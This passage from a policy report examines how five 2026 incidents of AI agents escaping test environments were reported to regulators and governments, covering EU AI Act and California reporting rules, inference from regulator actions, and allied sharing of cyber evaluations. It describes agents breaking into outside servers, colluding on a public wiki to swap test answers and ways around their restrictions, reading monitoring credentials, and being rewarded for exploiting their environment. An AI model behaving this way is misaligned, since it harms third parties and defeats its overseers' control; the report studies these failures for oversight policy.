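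- Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during Anthropic's security tests. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) blames a configuration mistake that left the test environments connected to the internet.
- Thousands of OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a German website for programmers that anyone can edit, as a message board. They swapped answers to test questions and tricks for getting around their restrictions, as AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) reported.
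- OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Outside researchers say the agents tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw, which OpenAI says it could not confirm.
- OpenAI agents accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

### When each party knew

| Incident | When it happened | Developer knew | AI Office told | Affected government told | Public learned |
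|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 9–13 | July 19; early signs from late May | Before July 21 | Unknown | July 16 from Hugging Face; July 21 from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | Unknown; by July 30 | Before July 30 | Unknown | July 30 |
| DseWiki | May 11 to July 2 | Unknown | Unknown; apparently by September 7 | Unknown | September 4 |
| RubyGems | May | Unknown | No formal report by September 18 | Unknown | September 11 |
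| Medicare portal | Unknown | August | Unknown | September 10 | Unknown; by October 6 |

The table covers the AI Office but not Cal OES, which has not published a list of the incidents companies reported to it. The April date for Anthropic's tests comes from Anadolu Agency's coverage of the company's announcement.

It is hard to say exactly when OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) gives July 19 as the day OpenAI detected suspicious activity, six days after the intrusion ended. But *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that an internal team had noticed by May 26 that models in testing were reaching the open internet. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised another alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue.

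A foreign government would want to hear about the first warning, which came 46 days before the intrusion began. But in May nobody outside OpenAI had suffered any known harm, so there was probably no serious incident to report under the EU's rules. OpenAI could therefore have met every reporting deadline without giving any warning of a weakness it had known about for weeks.

The public waited longest to learn of the incidents that OpenAI did not itself announce. The DseWiki activity ended 64 days before researchers published their findings on September 4. The gap for RubyGems was at least 103 days. The Hugging Face attack became public within three days of its end, but only because Hugging Face had its own security staff and chose to publish.

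### What the Commission heard

On July 31, a Commission official told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission of the incidents "bilaterally before they become public", according to The Indian Express. If that is right, OpenAI told the Commission within about two days of detecting the activity. The interval for Anthropic is unknown because the company has given no date for its discovery. It apparently started looking after the Hugging Face attack, so it may have known for only a few days before telling the Commission.

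The officials were promoting the AI Act, which the Commission could not yet enforce, and had an interest in showing that developers already cooperated. But neither company had an obvious reason to let a false claim of this kind stand, and neither risked a fine for late reporting at that point. The companies later gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it considered them insufficient and then sent requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

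Accounts of DseWiki are less consistent. On September 7, three days after the researchers published their findings, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered questions about the website. ABC Color quotes him confirming that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI and was examining it. He declined to say when it had arrived. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18, says instead that OpenAI had not reported DseWiki.

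Regnier's statement is the better evidence, because he spoke for the body that received the report. Euractiv was referring to its own coverage from earlier in the month, and OpenAI may have filed after that coverage appeared. Regnier may instead have meant a report on another incident, since he did not name DseWiki in his statement.

A foreign government needs the reporting date he withheld to judge whether confidential reporting works. If OpenAI reported in July, the Commission knew about a takeover of a German website weeks before the public did. If OpenAI reported on September 5, the Commission may have learned about it from the same website as everyone else. The German government may need the date too, since a report to the AI Office does not necessarily reach Berlin.

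A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. The Commission usually reveals less about a confidential channel. Foreign governments could tell from the statement that there was no formal OpenAI report to negotiate for at that point.

### How Australia found out

The Medicare case is the only one of the five with a known date for when the affected government was told. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 10 to 40 days later.

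A report on September 10 would have met California's 15-day deadline only if OpenAI had learned of the access on or after August 26. It would have missed the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, whatever day in August OpenAI found out. Neither rule required OpenAI to tell the Australian government anything, so how long Australia waited to hear depended on OpenAI, any duties under Australian law and whether another government passed on a warning.

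A government that hears directly from a developer can at least check its own systems straight away. The most urgent question in September was whether anyone had seen patients' records, and a government can look for the answer in its access logs without knowing how the model works.

The case came up at an Australian parliamentary hearing on October 6. Legislators can ask officials at such hearings when they were told and what they did next, and foreign governments can read the answers. But a parliament can hold a hearing only on an incident it has heard about, and the earlier cases show that this can take a long time.

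### Would California require a report?

Reporting was probably not mandatory in most of the five cases. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) tests the Hugging Face attack against the definition of a reportable incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of the four kinds of incident in that definition require actual harm, from bodily injury upwards. None of the five cases is known to have injured anyone or to have caused damage anywhere near $1 billion.

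That leaves the fourth kind, a model that deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena divide it into three elements and find each uncertain for Hugging Face:

1. Deception of the developer: OpenAI's models got past their restrictions and used stolen answers, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task.
2. Behaviour the test was not designed to elicit: OpenAI was testing hacking skills and did not plan an attack on a real company, so this element is arguably met.
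3. Materially increased catastrophic risk: Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because an intrusion with no injuries and limited financial harm is a long way from a catastrophe.

They wrote in July, when the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's August report strengthens the case for the first element. According to The Next Web, the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. But reading a credential does not amount to using it to deceive anyone, and the third element remains a problem.

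The definition fits the other cases even less well. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that Anthropic left the internet connection open by mistake during its tests, and that Claude got in through weak passwords or systems with no authentication. It is hard to call that deception of Anthropic. The DseWiki agents shared ways around their controls, which comes closer, but their use of a programmers' website shows little catastrophic risk by itself. If OpenAI's account of RubyGems is correct, there was nothing to report. The Medicare access would probably count only if the agents had concealed it from OpenAI and it showed a serious increase in risk.

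Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't tell whether a model was deceptive until someone has investigated, and a report is supposed to prompt that investigation. They would instead require reports of events that would change a government's understanding of the risks, even if nobody was harmed. By that test, the Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify and the DseWiki episode probably would too.

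### Would the EU require a report?

The European definition requires less severe harm, but its terms are more open to dispute, and DLA Piper (2025) describes many of them as undefined or vague. The Hugging Face incident is the strongest candidate for meeting the definition, because an intrusion into 41 servers could amount to serious harm to property. It also looks like the kind of serious cybersecurity breach that the Code gives companies five days to report. OpenAI detected the activity on July 19, so that deadline would have been July 24.

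Anthropic's three breaches could qualify on the same basis, depending on what damage the organisations suffered. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nothing was stolen from DseWiki and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. DseWiki has the closest connection to the EU of any target in the five cases, but the incident is among the hardest to fit into the definition.

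Whether the RubyGems incident had to be reported depends on whose account is right. If OpenAI's agents only retrieved public information, there was no serious incident. If they tried to exploit a flaw and failed, it was a near miss, which the Act does not require companies to report. A successful attack that caused serious damage would be reportable.

In the Medicare portal case, the EU would have to show more than access to private information, because EU fundamental rights law would not usually govern an Australian agency's records on Australians. A long disruption of the portal might count as harm to critical infrastructure, but none is known, and OpenAI could argue that an event in Australia poses no systemic risk in the EU.

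A company doesn't have to resolve these questions before it files. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission's template for incident reports says reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, so OpenAI may have reported DseWiki as a precaution. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI reads its duty to report fairly narrowly, but this rests partly on the claim that it didn't report DseWiki. If OpenAI did report it, then it reported an incident with no demonstrated harm and left out one in which researchers allege an attempted attack, a choice that a narrow reading of the law would not explain very well.

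### Does the AI Act cover models in testing?

Even an incident that fits the European definition might fall outside the Act if it involved a model not yet on the market, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said that an internal-only research model was primarily responsible for the attack. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that this exclusion probably puts the attack outside the Act's reporting rules.

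The Commission partly disagrees. Punto Informatico quotes an official who said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, giving Hugging Face as an example. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) also argues that this incident was reportable, but warns that future ones may not be.

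Article 2(8) offers the Commission some support, because its exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But that phrase more naturally describes a trial a company plans to run outside the laboratory. OpenAI had planned to keep its models off the internet, and a court might not accept that an escape turned a laboratory test into a real-world one. Still, a company could hardly claim that breaking into another firm's servers was part of its research.

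The Commission has another argument because the attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market and contains no explicit exception for testing them. OpenAI could reply that Sol played a smaller part in the attack, and that the tested version lacked safeguards that customers cannot switch off. The same issue arises for Anthropic. Anadolu Agency named Opus 4.7, which Anthropic has released, among the models that breached the three organisations, so the exclusion might depend on whether each test came before or after the release.

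If the Commission's reading prevails, the AI Office will still not be told about many early warnings. OpenAI's models reached the internet in May with no known effect on the EU market at the time, so the official's test would not have required a report of that discovery. If Küsters is right, the AI Office will receive incident reports on unreleased models only from companies that choose to send them. A foreign regulator that negotiated access to the AI Office's reports would then get much less information.

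California's SB 53 has the opposite gap to the EU AI Act, because it covers internal models but few events meet its definition of an incident. The Hugging Face attack may have caused enough harm to meet the European threshold, but the EU AI Act does not cover the model involved. SB 53 does cover that model, but the harm may have fallen short of California's threshold.

### What each account added

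Hugging Face, the victim, initially told the public far more about the damage than OpenAI, whose models had caused it. On July 16, Hugging Face reported more than 17,000 automated actions and left open whether the attacker had taken customer data, according to KQED. In a statement on July 21, OpenAI identified the models and explained that they had been taking a test. By July 29, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report and OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its statement, according to Fortune (2026).

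OpenAI made its most important disclosures in its technical report of August 26, which came 36 days after its first statement. In it, OpenAI revealed the May and June warnings and acknowledged that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Arnold and Llerena had asked in July whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before the attack, and the report confirmed that it had. A foreign government that judged OpenAI's monitoring by the July statement would have been too optimistic.

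OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also describes other third parties whose publicly exposed credentials the agents used in the attack. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) had already cited a Reuters report that the agents compromised a customer of Modal, another technology company. Foreign officials could use such names to find out whether firms in their own countries had been affected.

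Outsiders will struggle to check some claims in OpenAI's account. The company says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, according to The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*. Küsters doubts that such monitoring offers much practical protection, because spotting suspicious reasoning in one record is much easier than raising useful alerts across millions. A ministry would need to test the monitoring system on new incidents to know who is right.

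Outside investigators made some of the account easier to believe. In its July 29 update, OpenAI (2026) said that the security company CrowdStrike was checking its understanding of what the models had done, and that the AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research were assessing the models' behaviour. METR and Redwood found that more than 1,000 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators depended on OpenAI's cooperation, but they probably did not write their findings to please the company, because the findings embarrassed it.

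The researchers who examined DseWiki worked from the website, where they counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color. If the edit history is still available, a foreign government can repeat that count without asking anyone for access. From the website alone, the researchers could establish what the agents had posted, but not when OpenAI noticed or what instructions it had given them. In the RubyGems case, outside evidence did not settle the central question of whether OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a flaw. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used the registry but could not confirm the alleged attempt.

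The confidential reports added almost nothing that foreign governments could read. Commission officials confirmed that the companies had contacted them, and in one case said they had not received a formal report, but they did not release what the companies had told them. The reports may explain the root causes better than anything published, and their dates would help show whether OpenAI usually tells regulators before it tells the public.

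### The incidents nobody published

These five cases can't show how often AI agents escape control, or how often governments hear about it. Four involve OpenAI, but that may partly reflect how much outsiders investigated the company after the first one. OpenAI published further cases of unexpected model behaviour on September 16, along with a new internal framework for reporting incidents faster. By October 9, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen was also citing losses of control at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, according to Punto Informatico.

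Incidents are also more likely to become public if they leave traces where outsiders can find them. DseWiki was open to anyone, RubyGems is a public registry, and Hugging Face had people who could recognise an attack. If an agent entered a small company's private network, it might leave evidence that only the company and the developer could find, and they might not look for it.

Anthropic found three incidents in a review of more than 140,000 test runs. If another developer's models failed at the same rate, and it checked 5,000 randomly chosen runs, it would have only about a 10% chance of finding an incident. It could honestly report finding none even if its models had already broken into someone else's systems.

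## What regulators' visible actions reveal about confidential files

The AI Office has read filings that foreign officials haven't, so those officials can try to infer what the filings contain from how the Office behaves. This works only if the Office would have behaved differently with a different filing. Outsiders learn a lot from an investigation if a regulator opens one only when a filing shows poor security, but they learn nothing from a letter it sends to every company.

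### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its enforcement powers in late August 2026, when it sent two sets of requests for information. One set, on safety and security, went to some developers of the most advanced models, and the other, on training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies. EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen described the safety requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

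The first requests were probably sent on Monday, August 24, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, has probably seen the letters, since he quotes their title, "Simple request for information". Mondaq dates the requests to August 29, a Saturday, but that is too late for the first of them, because Virkkunen said in an interview published on August 26 that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The Commission confirmed both sets of requests at a press briefing on September 1, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

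OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack on August 26, revealing that staff had seen warning signs in May and June. The AI Office could have been reacting to that report if it sent its requests on August 29, but not if it sent them on August 24, though it might then have been reacting to earlier news of the attack.

### Were the October requests new?

On October 9, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of binding requests and said that several Chinese companies had also received them. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) noted that the Commission had not previously named any company. Five days later she mentioned the requests in a speech in Dublin, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

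In Dublin she was describing the same round of requests as in August. The subjects she listed were again security, external evaluation and monitoring. Constantin reports that on October 9 she was describing the "first" requests, so the names were the main new information in October.

The AI Office later sent OpenAI and Anthropic a new round of questions, asking about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. The AI Act's Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, has contributed questions to requests to the two companies since October 9, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission announced the new round on November 25 but did not say when it had sent the questions.

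### What the topics suggest about earlier filings

Authorities may request only information they strictly need, so the AI Office presumably thought it knew too little about the subjects it asked about. Its later questions are the most revealing, because it asked for all containment failures and would have had little reason to do so if it already had a complete list. An incomplete list would fit the gaps in the reporting rules, which don't cover near misses and may not cover models in testing. The panel's experts had also raised concerns that many incidents go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. A foreign government negotiating for access to the AI Office's incident reports should therefore expect them to be incomplete.

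The question about effects on the EU may have a legal purpose. The Commission claims authority over a model that escapes from testing only if the escape affects the EU market. It would need the companies' answers to defend that claim in court, even if it already had a good idea of what had happened.

Gaps are harder to infer from the August topics. Signatories of the Code of Practice must include outside evaluators' reports in their Model Reports, so a question about evaluators could mean that those reports were thin. But the AI Office may have asked companies that have not signed the Code and therefore never sent it a Model Report. None of the large Chinese developers has signed, so a safety request to one of them would suggest that the AI Office had no detailed file on the company, rather than an alarming one. Virkkunen didn't say whether the Chinese companies had received questions about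 safety or copyright.

Some of the questions were probably standard. Mätzler says providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties, so the AI Office seems to have chosen at least some questions by legal category.

The copyright requests reveal almost nothing about confidential files. Regulators sent them to companies that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A foreign official could roughly list the recipients by checking which companies have no summary online, but would learn nothing about any model's dangers.

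Nor do any of the topics reveal the companies' answers. A developer that received questions about theft may have excellent security.

### How much a request should change an estimate

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody outside the AI Office knows the real ones.

A foreign ministry starts with a 10% chance that a developer's file shows a serious shortfall in safety. It believes that the AI Office sends a request in 80% of such cases and in 30% of others. If the AI Office then sends a request, the chance of a shortfall becomes:

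(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 23%

In other words, out of 100 files, ten show a shortfall and eight of those lead to a request. Another 27 requests concern the 90 files without one. Only eight of the 35 requests therefore point to a real problem. The result is much weaker if the AI Office sends requests freely:

| | Requests in 30% of other cases | Requests in 70% of other cases |
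|---|---|---|
| Requests about files with a shortfall | 8 | 8 |
| Requests about other files | 27 | 63 |
| Chance of a shortfall after a request | 23% | 11% |
| Chance of a shortfall after no request | 3% | 7% |

At a 70% rate, the ministry learns almost nothing from a request, which raises the probability of a shortfall only from 10% to 11%. A request would make a shortfall more likely than not only if the AI Office sent one in fewer than 9% of cases without a shortfall.

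The ministry must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If it treated the October announcement as a second, independent request, it would apply the formula again and raise its estimate from 23% to 44%, even though the AI Office might have sent only the August letter.

For the copyright requests, the 70% column is probably closer to the truth, or even too generous. The safety requests were more selective, but Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had skipped some providers because it had already been in very close dialogue with them. A developer with a serious problem might well be among those the Commission talks to most. That would lower the 80% figure and make the absence of a request less reassuring than it appears in the table.

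### Other reasons for a regulator to act

The requests came 22 days after the AI Office's powers took effect. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen had said in advance that requests for information would become mandatory at that point, so some requests in August were likely regardless of what the files contained.

The AI Office was also growing. Agence Europe put its staff at 140, with 40 working on AI safety. At the end of July the Commission announced another 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). With a quarter more staff, the office could send more letters even if it had not found more problems.

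Public incidents are another obvious cause. On July 31, a Commission official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally" on what OpenAI and Anthropic had told it, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which does not receive filings under the AI Act, sent demands for documents to the same two companies on October 14, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny relays. If an agency without the European files chose the same companies, the published incidents are enough to explain the choice.

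Politics can also keep a regulator from acting. According to the same Associated Press article on WTOP News, large European antitrust fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump. If the Commission delayed an AI fine during trade talks, a foreign government could wrongly infer that the company's confidential file showed no problems.

### When silence is evidence

Economists have an argument, called unravelling, for treating silence as bad news. In a simple example, five developers' security merits scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each developer knows its own score and can publish it truthfully at no cost. If readers assume that a silent developer has the average score of 3, the developers with 4 and 5 gain by publishing. The remaining three average 2, so the developer with a 3 then gains by publishing too. The last two average 1.5, so the developer with a 2 also publishes.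 Only the developer with a 1 stays silent, and readers can infer its score from its silence.

This reasoning fails for the AI Office because Article 78 requires it to protect a confidential file whether the contents are good or bad. If it would stay silent in both cases, then by Bayes' rule its silence should not change the ministry's 10% estimate. The same is true of Cal OES and its incident reports.

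The argument is stronger for developers, who are free to publish much of what they file. But publishing a full Model Report could help competitors and attackers, so even a developer with good results may keep it private. When Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, none replied immediately. A company that had received no request could easily have said so, but the companies had little time to respond, and many lawyers advise clients to say nothing about their dealings with a regulator.

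A regulator's refusal to answer a question is also informative if its spokespeople answer others. In September, the Commission told journalists that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, but declined to give the date of an OpenAI report it had received. If it regularly answers when the facts are harmless, journalists will start to read a refusal as a sign of something awkward. Intelligence agencies avoid this by refusing to confirm or deny even harmless claims. The Commission came closer to that practice when it declined to discuss particular models or their availability in the EU, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

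### Deliberate signals

Regulators know that companies, voters and other governments are watching them. etailment reported that in September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for AI providers to put their affairs in order and get their most advanced models under control. The statement may have reflected what the Commission had read in the companies' filings. It was also an easy way to pressure the companies and look firm after a summer of embarrassing incidents.

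The Commission named OpenAI and Anthropic 46 days after it sent the first requests. Because the Commission chose the date, the timing is better evidence of its publicity plans than of anything in the files.

Virkkunen also said in October that the risks were mainly in cybersecurity for now, and that more serious ones, such as help with biological weapons, might come later. A foreign official can learn more from Anthropic's public system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which left open whether the model had crossed a weapons threshold, than from any hint in these remarks that the Model Reports contain nothing alarming about biology.

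Actions that require the regulator to commit resources are more credible. The Commission is building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment. It would be less likely to spend money on this if it were content to rely on company filings. Still, a careful regulator might want its own tests even if every filing so far had been excellent.

A regulator can also conceal its concerns. If the AI Office were worried about one developer, it could send the same questions to ten. Outsiders would then be in the same position as the ministry in the table's right-hand column.

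### Panels, penalties and delayed launches

The Scientific Panel's regular meeting on November 23 covered cyberattacks, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. Those are most of the risks the AI Act treats as systemic, so a foreign official can learn little from the agenda. The special meeting on October 9 was narrower. According to the European Commission, it covered loss-of-control incidents, recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better ones) and monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing). The last two had not appeared in the descriptions of the August requests. The AI Office may have become more worried about them, but researchers were discussing both openly.

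The panel includes American, British, Australian and Chinese nationals. The Commission appointed them in a personal capacity and they signed confidentiality declarations, so their governments can't expect briefings from them.

Formal proceedings would be better evidence of a problem than a request, because the Commission would probably not open them without suspecting a particular breach. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* presents the rules, in effect since August 10, 2026, for opening proceedings and hearing a company's reply to preliminary findings. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have fined any model provider under the Act.

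The reason for a fine matters more than its size. A fine for giving a regulator a misleading answer would be a reason to distrust the company's other filings and its public documents, but one for ignoring a request might have nothing to do with danger. Chinese companies, for example, may be unable to hand over data stored in China without official approval.

The Commission can also restrict a model or order its recall. Such an order would be rare, which would make it strong evidence of a serious shortfall. If the chance of a shortfall again starts at 10%, and the Commission restricts models in 20% of cases with a serious shortfall and 0.5% of others, an order would raise that chance to about 82%. The absence of an order would lower it only to about 8%, so a model's continued sale in Europe should give foreign governments little reassurance.

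Delayed launches are ambiguous because the developer usually makes the decision. If a model is available in the United States but not in the EU, the AI Office may have objected to its Model Report, or the developer may have wanted more time for paperwork or had too few chips to serve another market. A worldwide delay is even less likely to be caused by one regulator. Z.ai, for instance, held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to do its own safety work.

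### Delays and absences in the Chinese registry

A well-known Chinese model may be missing from CAC's registry because it didn't need its own entry. Internal models, products sold only abroad and new versions of a filed model may all be exempt. A foreign official who suspects a problem should check this first.

The official should then allow for the publication schedule. CAC published its national figures for July and August 2026 in mid-September, so a service that completed its filing on July 1 could have waited almost 11 weeks to appear in a national announcement. The official should check the provincial lists, which are published sooner, before drawing any conclusion.

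If a company has clearly applied and is still not listed months later, its filing may have stalled. But full filings are often slow, and the delay may also come from a mismatch between the product and its paperwork. The safety assessment mostly covers content and requires no weapons tests, so a model that could help design a pathogen would be about as likely to pass on time as one that could not. A delay is therefore no reason for a ministry worried about pathogens to change its estimate of that risk.

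A delay could still be useful evidence about censorship. If several of a company's chatbots were delayed while its coding tools were approved, the chatbots' answers to political questions would be a plausible cause. The ministry could test this by asking the company's released models political questions.

A service's disappearance from the registry after CAC had listed it would mean more, because someone must have removed the entry. But the company might have closed the product or merged it with another, so the official should check whether people in China can still use it. If they can, a dispute with CAC becomes more likely.

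New entries need the same caution. Some of the applications added in 2026 may have been running unregistered until CAC's campaign that year prompted their operators to register. If so, a foreign analyst who counted every new entry as a new product would overestimate how fast the industry was growing.

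## Safety information shared among allies and how excluded states see it

Officials infer what they can from a regulator's letters and registries because they have not seen the files. Some allied governments learn more directly, because a developer lets their experts test a model before its release or a friendly agency shares its findings. Every such arrangement leaves out some countries, which this report calls excluded states.

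Allies mostly share methods for testing models, and a few of them get access to the models. There is no public sign that they share filings held by regulators under any of the arrangements below. Article 78(5) of the AI Act would let the Commission share such filings, but only under a confidentiality arrangement, and it does not appear to have one with anyone.

### What each arrangement carries

| Arrangement | What it carries | Who can withhold it |
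|---|---|---|
| International network of testing institutes | Methods, joint tests and some research results | Each member |
| British agreements with American developers | Access to models, often before release | The developer and, in practice, the White House |
| American agreements with American developers | Access to models before release | The developer |
| G7 reporting scheme | Companies' answers to a questionnaire, which anyone can read | The company |

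The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). China and India are not members. The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The UK government announced the new name after a meeting in San Diego and became the network's coordinator.

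In their mission statement, ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, members say they plan to share the most relevant results of their research "as appropriate", and each member decides what is appropriate. A Kenyan official could therefore learn from the network how to build a hacking test, but could not insist on seeing the results of Britain's own test. The network's first joint test, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, so the members didn't have to share any secrets.

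The British and American institutes have had their own agreement since April 2024 to share information about models' capabilities and risks. Each also deals separately with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the American institute, CAISI, had added Google, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partners, Anthropic and OpenAI. Britain's AI Security Institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

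Allies might share more safety information through intelligence channels. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has drawn on the institute's test results, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The agency exchanges intelligence with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand through the Five Eyes alliance. GCHQ could easily share the test results this way, but the exchanges are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

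### What Britain saw and what it published

A foreign government can learn a lot without the power to demand filings, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows. AISI has no legal right to see a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), so it relies on developers' goodwill.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview before the model's deployment. Anthropic had announced the model on April 7, 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued progress on isolated hacking challenges and a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version. On May 13, AISI announced that this version had completed one simulated attack, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance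 rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that it completed another, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed one of AISI's simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Officials in Beijing could read these scores as soon as officials in Canberra could. The scores give a rough idea of how dangerous a model is without explaining how it broke in.

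The most striking result came on December 1 from Zero Energy, AISI's simulation of the computer network of a company that produces sensitive research. AISI had spent five months building the test, and its staff had expected it to last for months. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 worth of computing, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

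AISI described the result as a minimum and wrote that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". It probably meant that the test had not pushed the models to their limits, although a suspicious reader could take it as a hint that Britain was withholding other findings. The simulation favoured the attacker, since nobody was defending the network and the models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers get. Because of those missing safeguards, a government with only customer access could not repeat the test.

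OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before AISI published its findings, and OpenAI says the institute tested a pre-release version. If AISI also ran the test before the release, the British government had at least two weeks' head start on most others. Prime Minister Andy Burnham received the findings before giving a speech on AI the day before publication. The National Cyber Security Centre warned that some British business networks might now be at risk and told organisations to disconnect any system that did not need the internet. Companies outside Britain, such as those in Jakarta, could also follow that advice.

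In June 2026, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations of advanced models and to send the results to other federal officials instead, according to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes the story to the Wall Street Journal. CAISI still published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July, so the order either had exceptions or did not last. Even so, the restriction makes AISI's publications more valuable to governments with no access of their own.

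### Seventeen days without new models

On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had already kept the latest version of Mythos from the institute without explaining why. This was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model, according to Kelly's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

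RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that, under an executive order from June, developers can voluntarily give the US government a preview of their most capable models before any other "trusted partner" sees them. The threshold for including a model is classified, so allies cannot tell which models the order covers.

Britain regained its access after 17 days. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, partly credited conversations at a recent summit with King Charles III, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but said a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

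Cooperation between allies can also stall over matters unrelated to AI. In December 2025, the United States paused a $40 billion technology deal with Britain that covered AI, partly because of British food safety rules, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025).

### Who had to wait for Mythos

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave access to about 40 organisations, most of them American, so that they could repair their software first. Public bodies in other countries wanted access for the same purpose.

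| Who wanted access | When they asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, for the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA | Spring 2026 | ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September 10 |
| Indian government | April 2026 | The cybersecurity agency CERT-In had access by November |
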